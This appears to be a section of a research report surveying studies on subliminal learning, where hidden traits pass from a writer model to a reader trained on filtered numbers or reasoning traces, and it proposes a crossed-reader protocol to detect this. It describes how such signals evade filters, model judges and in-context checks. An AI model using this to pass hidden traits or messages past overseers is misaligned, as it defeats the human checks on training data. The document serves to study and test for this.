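Training on a writer's traces can adapt a reader to that writer, even if nobody designed a code for them to share. Some experiments include this training on purpose. Anthropic trained base models on original and paraphrased traces, and Markovian training uses the same weights to write and read. In other cases the training happened long before the test. DeepSeek's distilled models and OpenThinker-7B learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so if R1 is the writer, these readers have already been trained on thousands of examples of its reasoning.

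Much of what a reader learns from training on the writer's reasoning is visible in the text, including the writer's shorthand and usual methods. But training can also pass on traits that people can't find in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. The evidence for this effect comes from training models on text rather than putting it in their prompts, so a check that only uses prompts could miss it.

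### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it continue short lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Papers on the subject call the first model the teacher and the second the student, which correspond to the writer and the reader in this report.

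Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. After training on numbers from a copy that preferred cats, it did so in 91.1%. A control reader trained on numbers from a copy without that preference stayed at 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

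The filtering can be very strict. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the original procedure closely and kept only lists of whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. They also report that Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait in the data, either by having other models judge it or by in-context learning, which means putting the data in a model's prompt. Evidently, text that changed a model through training revealed little to models that only read it.

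The result was different when the writer and reader came from different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Dubiński and colleagues then showed that an ability can pass between models in the same way. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%, and had it answer general instructions. They removed anything about counting or spelling and trained a fresh copy on 11,000 of the remaining answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both models, which relate tokens to one another, the copy reached 59.8%.

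A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen writer's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting, so it could learn the task. This complicates the results for anyone who trains readers on traces and then measures their accuracy on new questions, because a related reader might improve for reasons unrelated to the explanations in the traces.

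### The same effect with chains of thought

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested the effect using reasoning traces. They prompted a writer to love a particular animal and had it solve GSM8K math problems. They discarded traces that mentioned the animal, had the wrong format or reached a wrong answer. They then trained a reader from the same base model on up to 1,024 of the remaining traces, and a control reader on traces from the model without the animal prompt.

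To measure the preference, they asked 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and calculated the probability that the reader would begin its reply with the animal. The table gives the average change during training, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Control traces | Traces from the animal-loving writer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.12 ± 0.46 | +1.07 ± 0.92 |
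| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.75 ± 1.23 | +1.03 ± 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.01 ± 0.14 | +0.32 ± 1.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.03 ± 0.04 | +0.86 ± 0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.04 ± 0.17 | +13.32 ± 6.17 |

Only Gemma shows a large effect, and the results for the two larger Qwen models are consistent with no effect. Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.1 points from number sequences in the same study, so a model that learns a trait from numbers may barely learn it from reasoning. However, the two settings used different amounts of training data.

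The averages don't show that a preference could rise sharply during training and then disappear. Preferences for animals that a model already liked also fluctuated more, even with control traces. A tester should therefore measure readers at several points in training and compare each one with its control at the same point.

A visible habit passes between model families much more easily. In another experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano solved the math problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on those traces. During training, an average of 74.6% of the Qwen model's answers to English questions were in French, up from 5.5%. Shorthand could presumably pass on in the same way.

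### Why common starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it, one sufficiently small training step on any of the writer's outputs moves the reader towards the writer, whatever the training text is about. The theorem applies when both models start from the same weights. In their supplement, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument, which takes only a few lines if the reader minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the writer's:

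1. Both models start with weights θ₀. Training changes the writer's weights by a small amount d, so they become θ₀ + d.
2. On the text that the reader will train on, the writer's outputs now differ from the reader's by about Jd. The matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
3. One small training step brings the reader's outputs closer to the writer's by changing the reader's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number.
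4. The product s · d shows whether the two changes point in similar or opposite directions. It equals η|Jd|², which can't be negative.

The reader's step therefore can't point away from the writer's change. The product is zero only when Jd is zero, which means the writer's change had no effect on these outputs. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the reader closer to the writer.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Training the writer to love owls adds 1 to its first weight, so its output rises by 2. With η = 0.1, the reader's step adds 0.4 to its first weight and 0.2 to its second. The distance between the two sets of weights falls from 1 to about 0.63, although the step also changes the reader's second weight, which the writer's training did not change in the writer.

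If the writer's change was a small training step that increased its preference for owls, a reader's training step with a positive component in that direction also slightly increases the reader's preference for owls. This happens even if the training text never mentions owls, as long as it produces outputs that depend on the weights the owl training changed.

Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem covers only the first step. Real training takes many steps, and J changes along the way. In their experiments with small image classifiers, transfer weakened when the writer had moved too far from the common starting point.

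Shared weights don't guarantee a noticeable effect either. Zhang and Chen trained a writer to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a reader from the same starting checkpoint on the writer's outputs for handwritten digits. A small, simple reader made this mistake about 41% as often as its writer, but two convolutional readers picked up almost none of the confusion. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested four language models and found meaningful transfer from prompted writers in only one, although each reader shared its writer's base model.

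The theorem also doesn't cover models with different starting weights. Two independently trained models differ in far more than their preference for owls, so the difference between them is not the small one used in the second step. If the models have different numbers of weights, the product s · d isn't defined. Transfer between models with different starting weights might still happen for another reason.

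### Do the models have to share weights?

In a very simple case, shared starting weights seem to affect how much one network learns from another's outputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a second network on random noise to match only some extra outputs of the first, which had no assigned meaning. The second network recognised 75.16% of digits if it had the same starting weights as the first and 9.52% if it didn't. Without this training it recognised 8.37%, and guessing would give about 10%.

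Hadley and Gultepe argue that language models also need the same initial weights for this transfer. They think a preference for owls changes a model's numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and that a reader can link those numbers to owls only if it has the same connections. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B before creating the writer and reader. The noise should weaken meaningful connections but add accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

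That is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a preference. It doesn't show that shared weights are necessary, because the writer and reader always received the same noised copy. Giving them different noise would test that claim more directly.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by training readers whose histories differed from the writer's in known ways. They used Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers had released versions with different initial weights (the random numbers a model has before pretraining), different orders of training text or different training text altogether. Two models with the same initial weights but different pretraining have already diverged by the time the reader trains on the writer's numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them either.

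The researchers did thousands of training runs with different settings. They counted the runs in which a reader gave the target animal a higher probability than every control reader did, and measured the size of the gain in those runs. The writer's numbers were ordinary sampled text, as traces usually are.

| Models | Writer and reader share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
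|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia-160M | Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia-160M | Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo-1B | Everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo-1B | Initial weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo-1B | Training text, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
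| OLMo-1B | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia-160M and 410M | Architecture type, not size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | Neither architecture nor size | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is statistically significant. For Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, chance would rarely put more than about 2% of runs above every control, but 19% were. The medians leave out the less successful runs, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than the figures in the last column. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after training so long that the readers got worse at ordinary language, though OLMo's language ability hardly suffered.

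While preparing the experiment, Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, described as having different initial weights, had not used different random seeds, so they had to train replacements. A tester who relied on the published description would have classed related models as unrelated.

### How far the results conflict

The two studies disagree about whether common weights are necessary, and Tang and colleagues' direct comparison is stronger evidence on that point. Their results still fit the view that a common base makes transfer through sampled numbers much stronger. In Pythia, the median gain was about 44 times as large when the models shared everything as when they shared neither initial weights nor data order. In OLMo, it was about four times as large.

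*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to love cats, wrote one million number sequences. A Qwen reader trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama reader trained on them did so in a few percent. The Llama model had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, so the small effect is probably real, though each setting had only one run. A smaller study could easily miss an effect this small and report no transfer.

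The two mechanisms could both operate, with accidental connections producing the strong effect between copies of one model. Associations that many models learn from ordinary text may produce the weak effect between different models. Hadley and Gultepe mention a possible association between cats and the number nine, from the saying that cats have nine lives. Tang and colleagues found that the frequency of each number can carry much of the signal. When they replaced the writer's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, the new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Nobody has yet shown that shared associations explain the transfer between different models.

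The advantage of a common base can disappear when the reader learns from the writer's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from the tokens it chose. When Tang and colleagues trained readers this way, the writer's preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the writer from a different base passed on more of the preference than one from the reader's own base. The writer's output can give "bear" a small probability even when the word never appears in the text. In a related version of the method, removing animal names from the calculation eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. A tester therefore needs to know whether a reader was trained on sampled traces or on probabilities.

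Hidden influence may also pass between model families more easily through reasoning than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes earlier work in which such influence passed between families through natural language, and other work in which it passed to a different model less easily through numbers than through language. But ordinary text gives a writer more ways to hint at a trait, so it is harder to be sure that the influence was hidden.

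### Paraphrased training data

Hadley and Gultepe report that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing the training data destroys the signal. Morgulis and Hewitt explain that Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the points in a text where writers with different preferences would choose different continuations. Paraphrasing could make these choices uninformative by changing them or the words around them.

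The finding may not apply to every kind of paraphrase. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence, which they describe as replacing the prompts in the training data. In their experiment with reasoning, they reworded the standard instructions about how to present the answer and left the traces unchanged. The readers still acquired the preference in many cases. That result weakens the case for paraphrasing prompts, but a transplant tester would have another model rewrite the reasoning, which the experiment didn't test.

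Paraphrasing the reasoning replaces many of the writer's choices, but it also adds the paraphraser's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a model with a preference for tigers paraphrased ordinary instruction data while preserving its meaning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acquired the preference from the paraphrases. A reader trained on paraphrases is, in effect, learning from the paraphraser. If a Qwen model paraphrases a Llama writer's traces, a Qwen reader may therefore pick up hidden traits from the Qwen paraphraser, and the tester could wrongly attribute them to the original reasoning.

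This is another reason to choose a paraphraser unrelated to the writer and the readers. The paraphraser should also have no unusual preferences of its own. Anthropic's experiment with paraphrased traces doesn't help here because it compared the readers' accuracy, not their other traits.

### Training readers from several base models

A tester can combine these comparisons by training several readers on the same traces. In the simplest version, one reader starts from the writer's base model and at least three start from unrelated ones:

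1. Set aside questions that no reader will train on, including some from a subject that the traces don't cover.
2. Have an unrelated model paraphrase the traces, and check that the content hasn't changed.
3. Train separate copies of each base model on the original traces, the paraphrases and a set of control traces. The controls should answer the same questions and be about as accurate and as long. If the concern is a trait that the writer acquired in later training, its earlier checkpoint can write them.
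4. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, and test the readers at several points in training.
5. Ask the held-out questions without any traces. Record accuracy, agreement with the writer and, separately, agreement on wrong answers.

Each reader's gain is its score minus the score of its own control. The possible results have different explanations:

| Gains on held-out questions | Most likely explanation |
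|---|---|
| Similar for all readers, with originals and paraphrases | The meaning of the traces teaches something that any model can learn |
| Smaller for all readers with paraphrases | The wording or notation helped, or the paraphrases lost some content |
| Larger for the related reader, but only with originals | The wording helps readers that share the writer's base, possibly through subliminal learning |
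| Larger for the related reader with both | The related reader learns the writer's methods more easily, or a hidden signal survived |
| Present only with one paraphraser's versions | That paraphraser added something of its own |

The third result could also occur without subliminal learning, because a model may learn more easily from text in its own family's style. The questions from another subject help separate these explanations. If only the related reader improves at something that never comes up in the traces, such as letter counting, subliminal learning becomes much more likely. Agreement on wrong answers also helps, since a reader that has learned a sound method shouldn't start making the writer's unrelated mistakes.

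A base model may also be quick to acquire traits from any writer. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. Swapping the writer and reader could greatly change how much transferred. The tester therefore needs a second writer, from one of the other base models, and the same crossed comparison used for readers that see traces in their prompts.

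The usual formula for the family effect can mislead here, because the writer's and reader's effects may multiply rather than add. Tang and colleagues trained different checkpoints of a Pythia model on one another's numbers. They could explain 95% to 98% of the variation by multiplying a factor for the writer by a factor for the reader and correcting for how close the checkpoints were. Suppose A's reader gains 12 points from A's traces and 8 from B's, while B's reader gains 3 from A's and 2 from B's. The formula gives a family effect of (12 + 2 − 3 − 8)/2 = 1.5 points. But A's reader gains four times as much as B's from either writer, so being related adds nothing. The tester can avoid this error by applying the formula to the logarithms of the gains, if they are all clearly above zero.

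Two writers, four base models, two versions of the traces and three seeds require 48 training runs, plus controls. That is manageable with small models and about a thousand traces, but detecting an effect of one or two points would require many more runs.

Repeating a public model's training is harder, but the tester can often compare the model with the one it started from. For a reader distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the tester would put new traces from R1 and from an unrelated writer in both models' prompts. If distillation helped the reader use both writers' traces equally, it probably made the reader better at following reasoning in general. If it helped more with R1's traces, the reader has adapted to R1, and its agreement with R1 is weaker evidence that another reader could follow the same text.
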